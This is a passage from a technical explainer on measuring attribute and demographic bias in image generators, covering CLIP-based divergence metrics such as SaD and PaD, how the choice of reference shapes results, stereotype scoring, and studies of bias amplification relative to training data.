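Kim and colleagues avoid a cutoff by comparing the full distributions of scores for real and generated images. Their single-attribute divergence (SaD) measures the difference between the two distributions for each attribute and averages it over a list of attributes. Their paired-attribute divergence (PaD) compares the joint distributions of two attributes' scores, so it can detect when a generator draws the right number of men and the right number of eyeglasses but puts glasses on too many or too few of the men.

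Both measure distance from a reference, usually the generator's training images, so a generator that exactly reproduces a biased training set gets a perfect score.

### From a list of attributes to one number

The auditor first has to choose the attributes. When the training images have no captions, Kim and colleagues caption them with a model called BLIP and keep the most frequent words and phrases, usually 20. Their list for FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits from the photo site Flickr, starts with "woman", "man", "person", "glasses" and "suit", and also includes "cell phone" and "microphone". They also tried attributes generated by a GPT language model, such as "hooded eyes" and "soul patch", and a list based on CelebA's labels.

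CLIP then gives every image in both sets a centred score for "a photo of [attribute]". To turn the scores into a distribution, the program replaces each score with a small bell curve and adds up the curves. This is kernel density estimation:

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi\!\left(\frac{s-s_i}{h}\right)$$

Here $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the scores, $\phi$ is the standard bell curve, and $h$ is the bandwidth, which sets the width of each curve. A very small bandwidth gives a jagged result that reflects random variation in the sample, while a large one can merge the separate humps for people with and without glasses. Kim and colleagues use Scott's rule, $h=\sigma n^{-1/5}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. This gives a bandwidth of 0.11 standard deviations for 50,000 images and 0.40 for 100 images.

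The Kullback-Leibler divergence then compares the two curves. If $p$ is the density for real images and $q$ the density for generated ones, it is

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,ds$$

This is zero when the curves are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Kim and colleagues introduce their measures with a training set of equal numbers of dogs and cats, and a generator that draws three dogs for every cat. If the score identified the species perfectly, the integral would become a sum with two terms:

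$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.75}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.25}\approx 0.144$$

Putting the generated images first gives a different number:

$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.5}+0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.5}\approx 0.131$$

The order matters much more when the generated images lack something found in the real ones. For a generator that draws only dogs, the divergence is infinite with the real images first and 0.69 with the generated images first. Bell curves never reach zero, so the published values stay finite, but omissions still increase them substantially. Suppose 20% of real pictures show a hat. With the real images first, a generator that shows hats in 10% of its pictures gets 0.044 nats, while one that shows them in 30% gets 0.026. Kim and colleagues put the real images first. *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026), a successor with a different attribute score, puts the generated images first, so the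 two versions of SaD aren't interchangeable.

SaD is the average over all $M$ attributes:

$$\text{SaD}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\text{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q_i)$$

An average can hide a large gap in one attribute. If a generator produces the 3:1 ratio of dogs to cats and matches the reference on 19 other attributes, its SaD is 0.144/20, or 0.0072. A generator that moves all 20 attributes from 50% to 56% gets the same SaD. The choice of attributes also weights the average. The list based on CelebA includes "man", "woman", "beard", "makeup" and "red lip", so a shift in gender counts several times. The divergence for each attribute is therefore more useful to an auditor than the average.

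Even the separate divergences are hard to compare, because CLIP doesn't identify dogs, cats or anything else perfectly. If the dog scores and the cat scores form two bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart, the overlap reduces the 0.144 nats to about 0.076. If the centres are one standard deviation apart, only 0.027 remains. Separations of this size are realistic. On a mixture of face and furniture pictures, Lu and colleagues measured how far the centred score separates images with an attribute from images without it. The average was 1.75 standard deviations for five local attributes, such as eyeglasses, but only 0.72 for eleven that involve the whole face, such as gender. The same error in frequency therefore gives a larger divergence for an attribute that CLIP detects well, so the attribute at the top of a SaD chart isn't necessarily the one the generator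 gets most wrong.

### Too much or too little

A divergence is never negative, so it can't show whether a generator draws too many glasses or too few. Kim and colleagues add the mean difference for this purpose. The formula in their paper subtracts the generated mean from the real mean, which would make an excess negative. Their explanation and results have it the other way round: a positive value means that the attribute is stronger in the generated images, and they interpret Stable Diffusion's negative values as missing objects. Kim, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Attribute-Based Interpretable Metrics for Generative Models*, the project page for the paper, give the same interpretation. The formula they meant must be

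$$\Delta(a)=\frac{1}{N_{\text{gen}}}\sum_{j}\text{HCS}(y_j,a)-\frac{1}{N_{\text{real}}}\sum_{i}\text{HCS}(x_i,a)$$

where the $y_j$ are generated images, the $x_i$ are real ones and HCS is the centred score. An auditor who copies the printed version but follows the printed explanation will report every excess as a shortage.

The mean difference can miss changes that SaD detects. Suppose half of the doctors in a set of photographs smile broadly and half don't smile, while every generated doctor smiles faintly. The two sets' average smile scores can be equal even though the distributions barely overlap.

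### Pairs of attributes

For PaD, the program estimates a joint density over two scores, takes the divergence between the real and generated versions, and averages over all pairs. A list of 20 attributes has 190 pairs. Here is an invented example with 100 real and 100 generated doctors:

| | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Men with glasses | 30 | 10 |
| Men without glasses | 20 | 40 |
| Women with glasses | 10 | 30 |
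| Women without glasses | 40 | 20 |

Both sets have 50 men, 50 women and 40 people with glasses, so SaD would be zero if the attribute scores were perfect. The joint divergence, however, is 0.36 nats.

PaD doesn't isolate the relationship between two attributes. For any pair, the joint divergence equals the divergence for the first attribute plus the average divergence in the second among images with the same value of the first. A generator that draws too many men therefore raises PaD for every pair that includes "man". If all attributes were independent in both sets, PaD would be twice SaD. To check whether a generator gets the link between gender and glasses wrong, an auditor can subtract the divergence for gender from the joint divergence, which leaves the average divergence in glasses among people of the same gender.

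### Tests with known differences

Kim and colleagues tested SaD and PaD by deliberately introducing differences between two separate sets of 30,000 FFHQ portraits. They treated the second set as generated images and gradually added portraits that an image-editing model had altered to show makeup or bangs. Both measures rose in proportion to the number of altered portraits, while FID and other standard measures stayed flat. Makeup or bangs contributed most to SaD, and unusual pairs such as "man" with "makeup" contributed most to PaD.

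The most informative control used the same editing model with the neutral prompt "person". Neither measure rose, so editing artifacts can't explain the main result. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own score and saw the same pattern. They also added photographs of chairs to COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday scenes, and again both measures rose.

A second experiment tested whether PaD detects a relationship that SaD misses. Kim and colleagues drew three sets of 10,000 portraits from CelebA, with the same numbers of men, women and people with eyeglasses in each. Only men wore glasses in sets A and B, and only women did in set C.

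| Comparison | SaD | PaD, all pairs | PaD, men and eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1.52 | 6.14 | 5.68 |
| A with C | 1.51 | 9.60 | 251.34 |

As intended, SaD stayed the same and the value for the relevant pair rose 44-fold. The average over all pairs rose by only 56%, so an auditor who saw only this average could easily mistake the difference for a mild one.

Lu and colleagues ran a similar test. With the centred score, the divergence for eyeglasses alone rose from 3.89 to 93.86 when the glasses moved from men to women. With their own score, it rose from 4.52 to 693.97, while the average for the other attributes stayed at 1.1. They interpret the larger rise as greater sensitivity, but if each set has the same share of people with glasses, a score that measures only glasses should have the same distribution in all of them. Either the shares differed (Lu and colleagues don't mention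 matching them) or the score depends on who wears the glasses, like the "jeans" score that differed between women and men in the clothing audit. The rise in their PaD, from 2.80 to 79.00, is easier to interpret, though it also includes any change in the separate attributes.

Kim and colleagues also compared the measures with the judgment of 40 people. Participants compared a set of portraits in which half the people smiled with sets in which 0% to 100% did, and marked whether the two sets differed. Both SaD and the share of participants who noticed a difference rose steeply when fewer than 30% or more than 80% smiled, and changed slowly in between. In another task, participants ranked three sets by how closely they matched a reference in which being a man and smiling were perfectly correlated. About 94% ranked the sets correctly, and PaD gave the same order: 4.57 for the set with the same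 correlation, 38.43 for the one with no correlation, and 117.58 for the reverse. Agreement on such extreme differences, in photographs with known labels, is reassuring about the order of the scores but provides little evidence about whether people would notice a difference between SaD values of 8 and 10.

### How many images the numbers need

Two samples from the same population always differ a little, and any difference raises the divergence, so small samples inflate both measures. When Kim and colleagues repeated one measurement with different random samples, the average SaD fell from 8.56 with 10,000 images to 7.85 with 50,000, and its standard deviation fell from 0.35 to 0.16. PaD fell from 24.02 to 19.76 and was still falling slowly at 70,000 images, because estimating a joint density takes more data. They recommend using more than 50,000 images.

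To interpret a result, an auditor also needs the noise floor, the score that two sets of real images get when compared with each other. Several of Kim and colleagues' experiments provide one:

| Face photographs compared | Images per set | SaD | PaD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate samples from FFHQ | 30,000 | 0.61 | 3.82 |
| 6.7% with eyeglasses, 6.5% with eyeglasses | 50,000 | 0.63 | 3.42 |
| 6.7% with eyeglasses, 4% with eyeglasses | 50,000 | 0.89 | 4.05 |
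| 6.7% with eyeglasses, 2% with eyeglasses | 50,000 | 1.54 | 5.66 |
| Sets A and B of the eyeglasses test | 10,000 | 1.52 | 6.14 |

Removing 70% of the people with glasses raised SaD to 1.54. Two sets built by the same rule reached nearly the same value, 1.52, just because they had 10,000 images each. (The attribute that contributed most did change from "beard" to "eyeglasses" once the share fell to 4%, so the breakdown picked up the difference better than the average did.)

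The floor is only valid if it is measured under the same conditions as the comparison between real and generated images. The auditor should split the real images at random into parts as large as the generated set, and use the same attributes, CLIP checkpoint and bandwidth throughout. Scott's rule makes it harder to keep the bandwidth fixed because it calculates a separate one for each set from its size and spread. Repeating the split many times gives a range of values that the difference between real and generated images has to exceed to count as more than sampling noise.

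A generator that scores below the floor may be copying real images. When Kim and colleagues replaced images in one FFHQ sample with exact copies from the other, SaD fell steadily from 0.61 with no copies to 0.29 when half the images were copies and zero when all were. An auditor who treats lower scores as better would therefore rank a copying generator first.

The size of the published numbers has no clear meaning either. Kim and colleagues report their main results in units of $10^{-7}$, which would give StyleGAN2, a face generator, a SaD of $7.5\times10^{-7}$ nats. Sampling noise alone should produce more than that, since two random samples of 50,000 images each differ by about $2\times10^{-5}$ nats on average, even for a yes-or-no attribute. The numbers must therefore include additional scaling, and they are useful only for comparisons within the same set-up. Lu and colleagues report $2.25\times10^{-3}$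 for the same generator with their method.

Samples this large aren't feasible for many bias audits. One hundred pictures of doctors are too few to estimate 20 densities well, let alone 190 joint ones. The mean difference is more practical at this scale. With 100 real and 100 generated images, its 95% margin of error is about 0.28 standard deviations of the score, which is small enough to detect a large gap in glasses or white coats.

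### What the measures found in older generators

Kim and colleagues applied SaD and PaD to generators from 2022 or earlier, so their findings are mainly useful as examples of what the method can reveal. Most of the models draw faces without a text prompt. Several are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by competing with a second network that tries to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. Others are diffusion models, which start from noise. Each model's 50,000 pictures were compared with 50,000 FFHQ portraits under two attribute lists:

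| Generator | SaD, CelebA list | PaD, CelebA list | SaD, caption list | PaD, caption list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (GAN) | 7.52 | 19.22 | 6.70 | 18.44 |
| StyleGAN3 (GAN) | 7.79 | 19.73 | 6.60 | 18.56 |
| StyleGAN1 (GAN) | 11.35 | 27.25 | 10.04 | 26.96 |
| StyleSwin (GAN) | 10.76 | 26.56 | 14.41 | 34.41 |
| Latent diffusion, 50 steps | 10.42 | 25.36 | 12.97 | 31.87 |
| Latent diffusion, 200 steps | 14.04 | 30.71 | 10.36 | 26.03 |
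| iDDPM (diffusion) | 14.78 | 34.04 | 15.81 | 38.48 |
| ProjectedGAN (GAN) | 17.61 | 41.53 | 16.06 | 40.09 |

ProjectedGAN is the paper's best example of a problem that a standard metric missed. It has the worst SaD and PaD under both lists, although its FID is competitive. Kim and colleagues suggest that its training matches the overall statistics of an embedding space, which is close to what FID measures, without matching individual attributes.

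They also conclude that ProjectedGAN does especially badly on relationships between attributes, such as babies without beards. The table doesn't support this. ProjectedGAN's PaD is 2.4 to 2.5 times its SaD, and the ratio for all the models lies between 2.2 and 2.8, so its PaD is about as high as one would expect from its high SaD. Its three worst pairs on the CelebA list are "man" with "woman", "red lip" with "makeup" and "child" with "makeup". The "child" with "makeup" pair is also among the three worst for all three StyleGANs.

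The effect of using more steps in latent diffusion, which removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, depends on the attribute list. More steps usually give better pictures, but going from 50 to 200 raised SaD from 10.42 to 14.04 on the CelebA list, and Kim and colleagues found that the longer process produced too many earrings and necklaces. On the caption list, the same change lowered SaD from 12.97 to 10.36. Both differences are far larger than the sampling noise at 50,000 images, so the choice of attributes reversed the ranking of the two settings. Kim and colleagues write that the two lists show the same tendency, which is true of the best and worst models but not of these two settings.

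Lu and colleagues tested the same two settings with their own score and 20 attributes from CelebA. SaD again rose with more steps, from 5.64 to 6.44 (in units of $10^{-3}$), with "bald head" contributing most and jewellery also near the top. But FID also worsened, from 8.85 to 9.53, whereas Kim and colleagues had reported an improvement. Both studies therefore support the excess of jewellery, but only Kim and colleagues reported a conflict between FID and SaD.

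Another of Kim and colleagues' conclusions is that diffusion models handle colour and texture badly, and that GANs do better. They compared generated cats with photographs, using one list of colours and fur patterns and another of shapes such as "pointy ears" and "long tail":

| Generator | SaD, colour | SaD, shape |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN1 | 139.03 | 169.76 |
| StyleGAN2 | 112.06 | 132.41 |
| iDDPM | 46.93 | 32.48 |

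iDDPM matches the real images less well on colour than on shape, while the StyleGANs do the opposite. But iDDPM's colour divergence is less than half of StyleGAN2's, and it matches the real colours better than either GAN. It may still have a specific problem with striped or dotted fur, which stood out in its results. Comparing colour with shape within one model is also doubtful, because CLIP may detect "striped fur" more reliably than "wide-set eyes".

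The test of text-to-image models compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with version 2.1. Each model generated 30,000 images from COCO captions, which also supplied the 30 attributes used in the comparison. Version 2.1 reportedly had the better FID, but its SaD was almost twice as high. On LAION-2B, another set of captioned images, SaD was 32.30 for version 2.1 and 14.26 for version 1.5. The attributes with the largest divergences all had negative mean differences, so both models tended to leave things out, such as some of the people in a group or the plates on a table.

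Some of that pattern could come from the formula, which penalises omissions more than excesses. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides better evidence because it uses a different measure. It compares real and generated images on 32,000 visual concepts that a network learned without a list of words. The differences leaned toward omission in all four generators tested, and more strongly in Stable Diffusion 2.1 (a skewness of −0.54, where zero is symmetric) than in 1.5 (−0.40). *MineTheGap* (2025) also ranks an early version ahead of later ones, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 the least biased of four models, followed by 2.1, 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell. Its bias measure compares 15 images of a prompt with 15 varied descriptions of it, so it mostly captures how repetitive the images are.

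### Newer scores and attribute lists

An attribute's centred score depends on which other attributes are in the list, a problem Lu and colleagues aim to fix. In a list of six attributes, removing "long hair" brought the score for "short hair" almost to zero, and removing "elder" nearly doubled the score for "young". The extreme case is a list of two attributes. Their centre is halfway between them, so the two centred phrases point in opposite directions and each image's second score is its first with the sign reversed, even if the phrases are synonyms.

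Their replacement, RA-CLIPScore, compares CLIP's summary vector for the image, and the vector for each small patch, with "This is a photo of [attribute]" and "This is a photo without [attribute]". It uses a softmax to turn each comparison into a score between 0 and 1. The patch vectors skip the last attention step, which would mix in information from the whole picture. The method then adjusts the patch scores according to how strongly the patches are connected in earlier layers, and adds up all the scores, giving more weight to the parts most similar to the positive phrase.

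CLIP handles negation poorly, which is an obvious objection to the second phrase. Lu and colleagues reply that the two phrases only need to define a useful direction. "Young" and "not young" do, since the average similarity to the difference between the phrases fell from 0.037 for babies to 0.011 for adults and −0.027 for elderly people. However, this test covers only one attribute, which is easy to check. The order of attributes by SaD also changed with the wording. Across four pairs of templates, the orders agreed only moderately (0.45, where 1 means identical order), although the top attribute was always the same.

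The gain in accuracy is small. Lu and colleagues repeated the CelebA labelling test after adding 12 irrelevant phrases, such as "giraffe" and "sofa", to the list. RA-CLIPScore labelled 79.75% correctly, raw similarity 79.44% and the centred score 79.30%. The centred score's advantage over raw similarity disappeared, which is a good reason to keep irrelevant phrases out of its list.

The patch scores can also be used to compare where attributes appear in real and generated images. For each position in the picture, Lu and colleagues subtract the average generated score from the average real one, so a positive value here means the attribute is stronger in the real images. They found that BigGAN, an older GAN, drew electric guitars at a diagonal of about 45 degrees, while the guitars in photographs had more varied poses. In a study with 29 people, this measure always agreed with the majority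 on which of two models better matched the diversity of the real images. Lu and colleagues made agreement more likely by choosing classes with clear spatial differences and pairing a model that scored badly on the measure with one that scored better.

Other recent work focuses on finding the attributes. A list taken from the captions of real photographs omits anything that appears only in generated images. *FairT2I* (2025) has a language model read the prompt and propose attributes that are likely to appear, on the grounds that nobody can write a suitable list for every prompt in advance. *AutoDebias* (2025) instead uses a visual question-answering model to examine a few generated images. For "doctor" it found bandanas, which a list from photographs of real doctors would probably not contain. With so few images, some attributes look common by chance, so *AutoDebias* acts only on those above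 a frequency threshold. Testing on newly generated images would be safer, because an attribute chosen for its high frequency in one sample tends to be less frequent in the next.

*MineTheGap* also searches for the prompts, using a language model to rewrite them repeatedly and find those that produce the least varied images. It found some biases that no demographic list would include. For example, FLUX.1 Schnell always put a playing dog on grass, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 always showed violets in close-up.

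Some newer audits still compare attributes but don't use CLIP similarity as the score. *DIMCIM* (2025) uses a vision-language model to estimate how strongly each attribute appears, then subtracts the average for the alternatives, such as other materials for a dining table. When the model received the full prompt, the background affected the scores, so *DIMCIM* gives it only a short phrase such as "a metal dining table". *ContextBias* (2026) has GPT-5-mini fill in a fixed form for each image. Unlike a contrast pair, the form allows "unknown" when the image doesn't show the attribute. Labels like these let an auditor compare percentages directly instead of estimating densities, but the result depends on how accurate the labels are.

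People can also check such scores, but their judgments too depend on how precisely the attribute is specified. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) found that people judged the diversity of images much more accurately when the instructions named the attribute to look at.

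## Choosing the reference that a gap is measured against

Changing the reference can turn an excess into a shortage without altering a single image. Suppose a generator makes 400 images for the prompt "a pharmacist", and 60% of them show men and 90% show white coats. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Reference | Men in reference | Gap | White coats in reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
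| Training images captioned "pharmacist" | 70% | −10 points | 75% | +15 points |
| Equal shares | 50% | +10 points | no sensible value | – |
| Workforce statistics | 38% | +22 points | not counted | – |
| Photographs taken in pharmacies | 62% | −2 points | 70% | +20 points |

The generator draws too few men, too many, far too many or about the right number, and all four results are correct.

### What each reference is good for

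Comparing generated images with the training images shows whether the generator inherited a skew or added one, and therefore whether the data or the model needs to change. But a generator that copies a biased training set gets a good score, as Kim and colleagues concede about SaD. They suggest that auditors concerned with fairness choose race and gender as the attributes, but that doesn't solve the problem. If 70% of the pharmacists in the training images are men, a generator that draws 50% men still gets a worse score for gender than one that draws 70%. Lu and colleagues kept the training images as the reference in their 2026 version.

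Training shares are also hard to obtain. Auditors can study Stable Diffusion's training images because they come from LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, but nobody recorded the gender or age of the people in them. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) estimates both by running face classifiers on a sample of a million image addresses. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labels nearly 200 million people in a smaller LAION collection and finds 42% men and 35% women, with the rest mixed or unclear. Race and ethnicity were much harder to label. The classifier marked more than half of the people "unclear", and human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than with the classifier (Cohen's kappa of 0.654 against 0.638, where 1 is perfect agreement).

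Equal shares require no data, and they don't carry past discrimination in a profession over into its pictures. Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs*, measure closeness to equal shares with normalised entropy:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of group $k$ and $K$ is the number of groups. The score is 1 for equal shares and 0 if only one group appears. It falls slowly as the skew grows, since 60% men gives 0.97 and even 82% gives 0.68. The score is the same for 60% women as for 60% men.

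A target of equal shares depends on how the auditor divides people into groups. Girrbach and colleagues use seven racial and ethnic categories, three of them Asian, so equal shares would make 43% of the people Asian. Merging those three categories into one would lower that share to 20%. There is also no reason to expect half of the pictures to show a white coat or a turban.

Population statistics are the natural reference when the concern is that pictures mislead people. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common a group is. They also report an earlier study in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of the United States workforce figures. But a workforce figure belongs to one country and one year, and the prompt "a pharmacist" specifies neither. Matching the figure also reproduces any exclusion that shaped the workforce.

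A curated set of photographs can supply information that workforce tables lack, and CLIP errors that affect photographs and generated images equally partly cancel. However, the set reflects the choices of whoever took and selected the pictures, so the invented pharmacy photographs can show 62% men when the profession is 38% men. Scores can also vary considerably with the collection used. Kim and colleagues' SaD for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 24.37 against COCO photographs but 14.26 against LAION images, and version 2.1 also scored better against LAION. Models trained on LAION would be expected to score better against it, although the prompts probably differed too.

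### Stereotypes as over-representation

Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, use population statistics to separate stereotypes from other biases. They argue that a stereotype has a direction. A generator that draws mostly women as doctors is biased, but it doesn't repeat the common stereotype that doctors are men. Their stereotype score therefore counts only an excess over the real-world share:

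$$\Psi(A)=\max\big(0,\;P(A\mid D,C)-P^*(A\mid C)\big)$$

$C$ is a concept such as "Iranian", $A$ is an attribute such as a turban, and $D$ is the set of generated images. $P$ is the attribute's share in those images, and $P^*$ is its share in reality. The images contain a stereotype if the score reaches a chosen margin $\zeta$.

To find candidates, Dehdashtian and colleagues asked ChatGPT for at least 15 possible stereotypes per nationality, with one sentence describing the presence of each and one describing its absence. They generated 2,000 images per nationality with each of three models, using prompts such as "A photo of an Iranian person". CLIP then assigned each image to the closer sentence. These are some of the results, in percent:

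| Attribute | Reference | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian: man | 50 | 98.0 | 99.8 | 83.6 |
| Iranian: turban | 0.2 | 27.3 | 69.0 | 38.2 |
| Iranian: beard | 34 | 96.6 | 99.7 | 83.5 |
| Indian: man | 51 | 78.5 | 78.1 | 31.6 |
| Indian: turban | 2 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Indian: tilak or bindi (forehead mark) | 50 | 61.7 | 59.3 | 86.7 |
| Mexican: man | 48 | 95.1 | 85.0 | 50.1 |
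| Mexican: moustache | 25 | 77.8 | 34.1 | 84.7 |
| Mexican: hat | 50 | 77.3 | 49.2 | 94.4 |
| Mexican: sombrero | 50 | 56.6 | 17.6 | 58.6 |

The turban result for Iranians is convincing because Stable Diffusion 3 scores 68.8 and would still score 67 if turbans were ten times as common as the reference assumes.

A score of zero is less informative because it depends on which candidate stereotype the language model generated. FLUX.1 draws men in 31.6% of its "Indian person" images, against a reference of 51%, and scores zero because the candidate was "man". With "woman" as the candidate, the same images would score 19.4.

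#### Where the reference shares come from

Seven of the 15 reference shares in the paper's results are exactly 50%. One is the share of men among Iranians, which is plausible as a statistic. The other six are for traditional clothes, forehead marks, vibrant clothes, hats, sombreros and embroidered clothing. According to the appendix, the paper treats an attribute as a choice and assigns it a 50% chance when precise statistics are hard to find. The moustache figure is half the share of men. The appendix names only one data source, which covers doctors in the United States, so the 0.2% for turbans has no stated source either.

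Assuming that half of all Mexicans wear hats and half wear sombreros implies that every Mexican who wears a hat wears a sombrero. Under these assumptions, Stable Diffusion 3 gets a stereotype score of zero even though it puts sombreros in 17.6% of its images. Dehdashtian and colleagues reject equal shares because that standard would require turbans in half of all pictures of Iranians, but they assume the same share for sombreros in their own reference.

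The assumed shares also affect how the models rank. Averaged over all 15 attributes, Stable Diffusion 3 scores 24.4 and FLUX.1 scores 23.6. If the six assumed shares were 10% instead of 50%, the averages would be 37.9 and 39.6, and Stable Diffusion 3 would rank above FLUX.1. For a single attribute, the order of two models can't reverse, because both are compared with the same number.

The paper also concludes that stereotypes are worse for nationalities with fewer internet users. It bases this on three countries, India with 881 million users, Mexico with 97 million and Iran with 78 million. The average score, over all models and attributes, is about 8 for Indians, 25 for Mexicans and 44 for Iranians. The order fits the conclusion, but Mexico and Iran have similar numbers of users and very different scores, so something other than the number of users probably matters more.

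#### A formula that doesn't match the shares

The paper's formula for the share of an attribute multiplies probabilities across images. With $p_i$ for the probability that image $i$ shows the attribute, it is

$$P(A\mid D,C)=\frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i+\prod_i(1-p_i)}$$

This formula would be appropriate if every image were evidence about one yes-or-no fact, but it doesn't give the proportion of images that show the attribute. If six out of ten images have a probability of 0.9 and the other four have 0.1, the formula gives 98.8%, although six of the ten probably show the attribute. With thousands of images, the result is nearly always close to 0 or 1.

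Dehdashtian and colleagues use yes-or-no labels, so each $p_i$ is 0 or 1. For any set that contains both labels, the calculation then gives zero divided by zero. Reported shares such as 27.3% and 69% almost certainly come from dividing the number of positive labels by the number of images, which is what an auditor should do.

The sentences that define the labels need checking too. One of ChatGPT's pairs for Tunisians contrasts wearing a traditional chechia with "not wearing any headwear". A person in a baseball cap fits neither description, and CLIP handles the negation poorly.

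#### Measuring variety

A generator could match the real share of men among doctors by drawing the same man and the same woman over and over. Dehdashtian and colleagues add the Weighted Alignment Score (WALS) to measure variety along an attribute. A singular value decomposition finds the main directions $u_i$ in the image embeddings, with a weight $\sigma_i$ for each. The attribute's own direction $\delta$ is the difference between the embeddings of its two sentences. WALS is the weighted average of their dot products:

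$$\text{WALS}(A)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,\delta\cdot u_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}$$

By this measure, FLUX.1 varied hats and turbans more than beards and moustaches, while Stable Diffusion 2 did the opposite. Stable Diffusion 3 tended to have low values for all three nationalities. The paper concludes that some models reduce stereotypes but also reduce variety.

The formula is a weak basis for that conclusion. A decomposition determines each direction only up to its sign, so $u_i$ and $-u_i$ are equally valid. If the weights are 3 and 1 and both dot products are 0.2, WALS is 0.2, but reversing the second direction gives 0.1 for the same images. The formula also doesn't subtract the average image embedding, so the first direction lies close to that average, and WALS mostly measures how closely the average aligns with the attribute.

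The standard deviation of the contrast-pair score across images is simpler and avoids both problems. But it wouldn't detect the generator that repeats the same two faces either, because switching between one man and one woman produces plenty of variation along the gender direction. To detect the repetition, an auditor has to compare the men with each other and the women with each other.

#### Tracing stereotypes and combining groups

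OASIS includes two more tools for tracing stereotypes inside a generator. One searches for text that matches a cluster of generated images. For FLUX.1's pictures of Iranians, it found phrases containing "Imam" and "Sheikh". The other measures how much each generation step moves the image towards an attribute. In one picture of an Iranian, age and beard formed within the first three steps, and little changed after step 20.

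A smaller test of "doctor" prompts shows why prompts that combine a nationality and an occupation need their own references. Stable Diffusion 3 drew men in 78% of its images of "doctor", 98% for "Indian doctor" and 100% for "Iranian doctor". FLUX.1 drew only men for "Indian doctor", although most of its "Indian person" images showed women. The relevant reference for "Indian doctor" is the share of men among Indian doctors, which can't be read from the share among Indians or the share among doctors.

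### Does a generator exaggerate its training data?

Several studies report that generators amplify bias, producing images more skewed than the data they learned from. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) warn that some of this evidence comes from comparing generated images with real-world statistics. Such a comparison can't distinguish a model that exaggerates the skew in its training data from one that reproduces it.

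Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made the comparison with the training data itself. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 LAION images whose captions mention it. They then generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". CLIP labelled perceived gender in both sets, and the analysis kept only pictures with one face and a gender probability of at least 0.9. With $G$ for the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ for the percentage in the training images, amplification is

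$$A=\lvert G-50\rvert-\lvert T-50\rvert$$

This combines two references, since it asks whether the generated images are further from equal shares than the training images are. Women made up 25% of the training engineers and 10% of the generated ones, so amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points. (The average excludes occupations where the training and generated images lean towards different genders.)

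However, on average, 59.5% of the captions state the person's gender, while the test prompts never do. Captions are also more likely to mention gender when it is unusual for the job, as they do for 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones. Removing captions with gender words therefore removes a disproportionate number of women from male-dominated jobs. Among engineers whose captions don't state gender, only 10% are women, the same share as in the generated images.

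Other differences matter too. "President" in a caption may mean the head of a company or a club, but Stable Diffusion usually draws a national leader. Seshadri and colleagues reduced such mismatches by choosing the 500 captions most similar to each prompt, according to a separate text-embedding model:

| Training images used as the reference | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
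| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |

Matching the texts thus accounts for about 65% of the original gap, though the proportion depends heavily on the prompt. Amplification fell to 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of …" but only from 17.57 to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of …".

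Seshadri and colleagues also tried the reverse, using the training captions as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, but this figure understates the problem because the generator follows a caption's stated gender 98% of the time, which leaves almost no room for amplification. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Between 2 and 4 points therefore remain unexplained, and other mismatches could account for part of that.

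The matched comparison is the right one for deciding whether the model learned its data faithfully, but users who type "an engineer" will see 10% women whichever comparison the audit uses.

Girrbach and colleagues tested the link to the training data by comparing, for more than 2,000 social categories, the share of women in LAION-400M images with the share in images from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. A straight-line fit explained 64% of the variation between categories for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. Their summary, that training data predicts 60–70% of gender bias, refers to this variation, not to the size of the bias. A generator that doubled every skew would fit a straight line perfectly, so a good fit doesn't rule out amplification.

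Amplification also depends on settings that users can change. Roos and colleagues trained small diffusion models on deliberately skewed datasets and varied the guidance scale, which controls how closely a generator follows its prompt. The same model produced images that were less skewed than its training data at low guidance and more skewed at high guidance. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 images for the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of generation steps. Image quality levelled off while the share of men was still rising. An audit that doesn't report these settings can't attribute a small amplification to the model.

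### From a target to a pass rule

Smith and colleagues distinguish between "target fairness", where an audit defines an ideal and measures the distance to it, and "threshold fairness", where it also sets the largest acceptable distance. They found that most fairness audits set a target but no threshold. A target is enough for exploring a model or comparing two of them, but a claim that a model is fair also needs a threshold, because without one any reduction in the gap can be counted as success.

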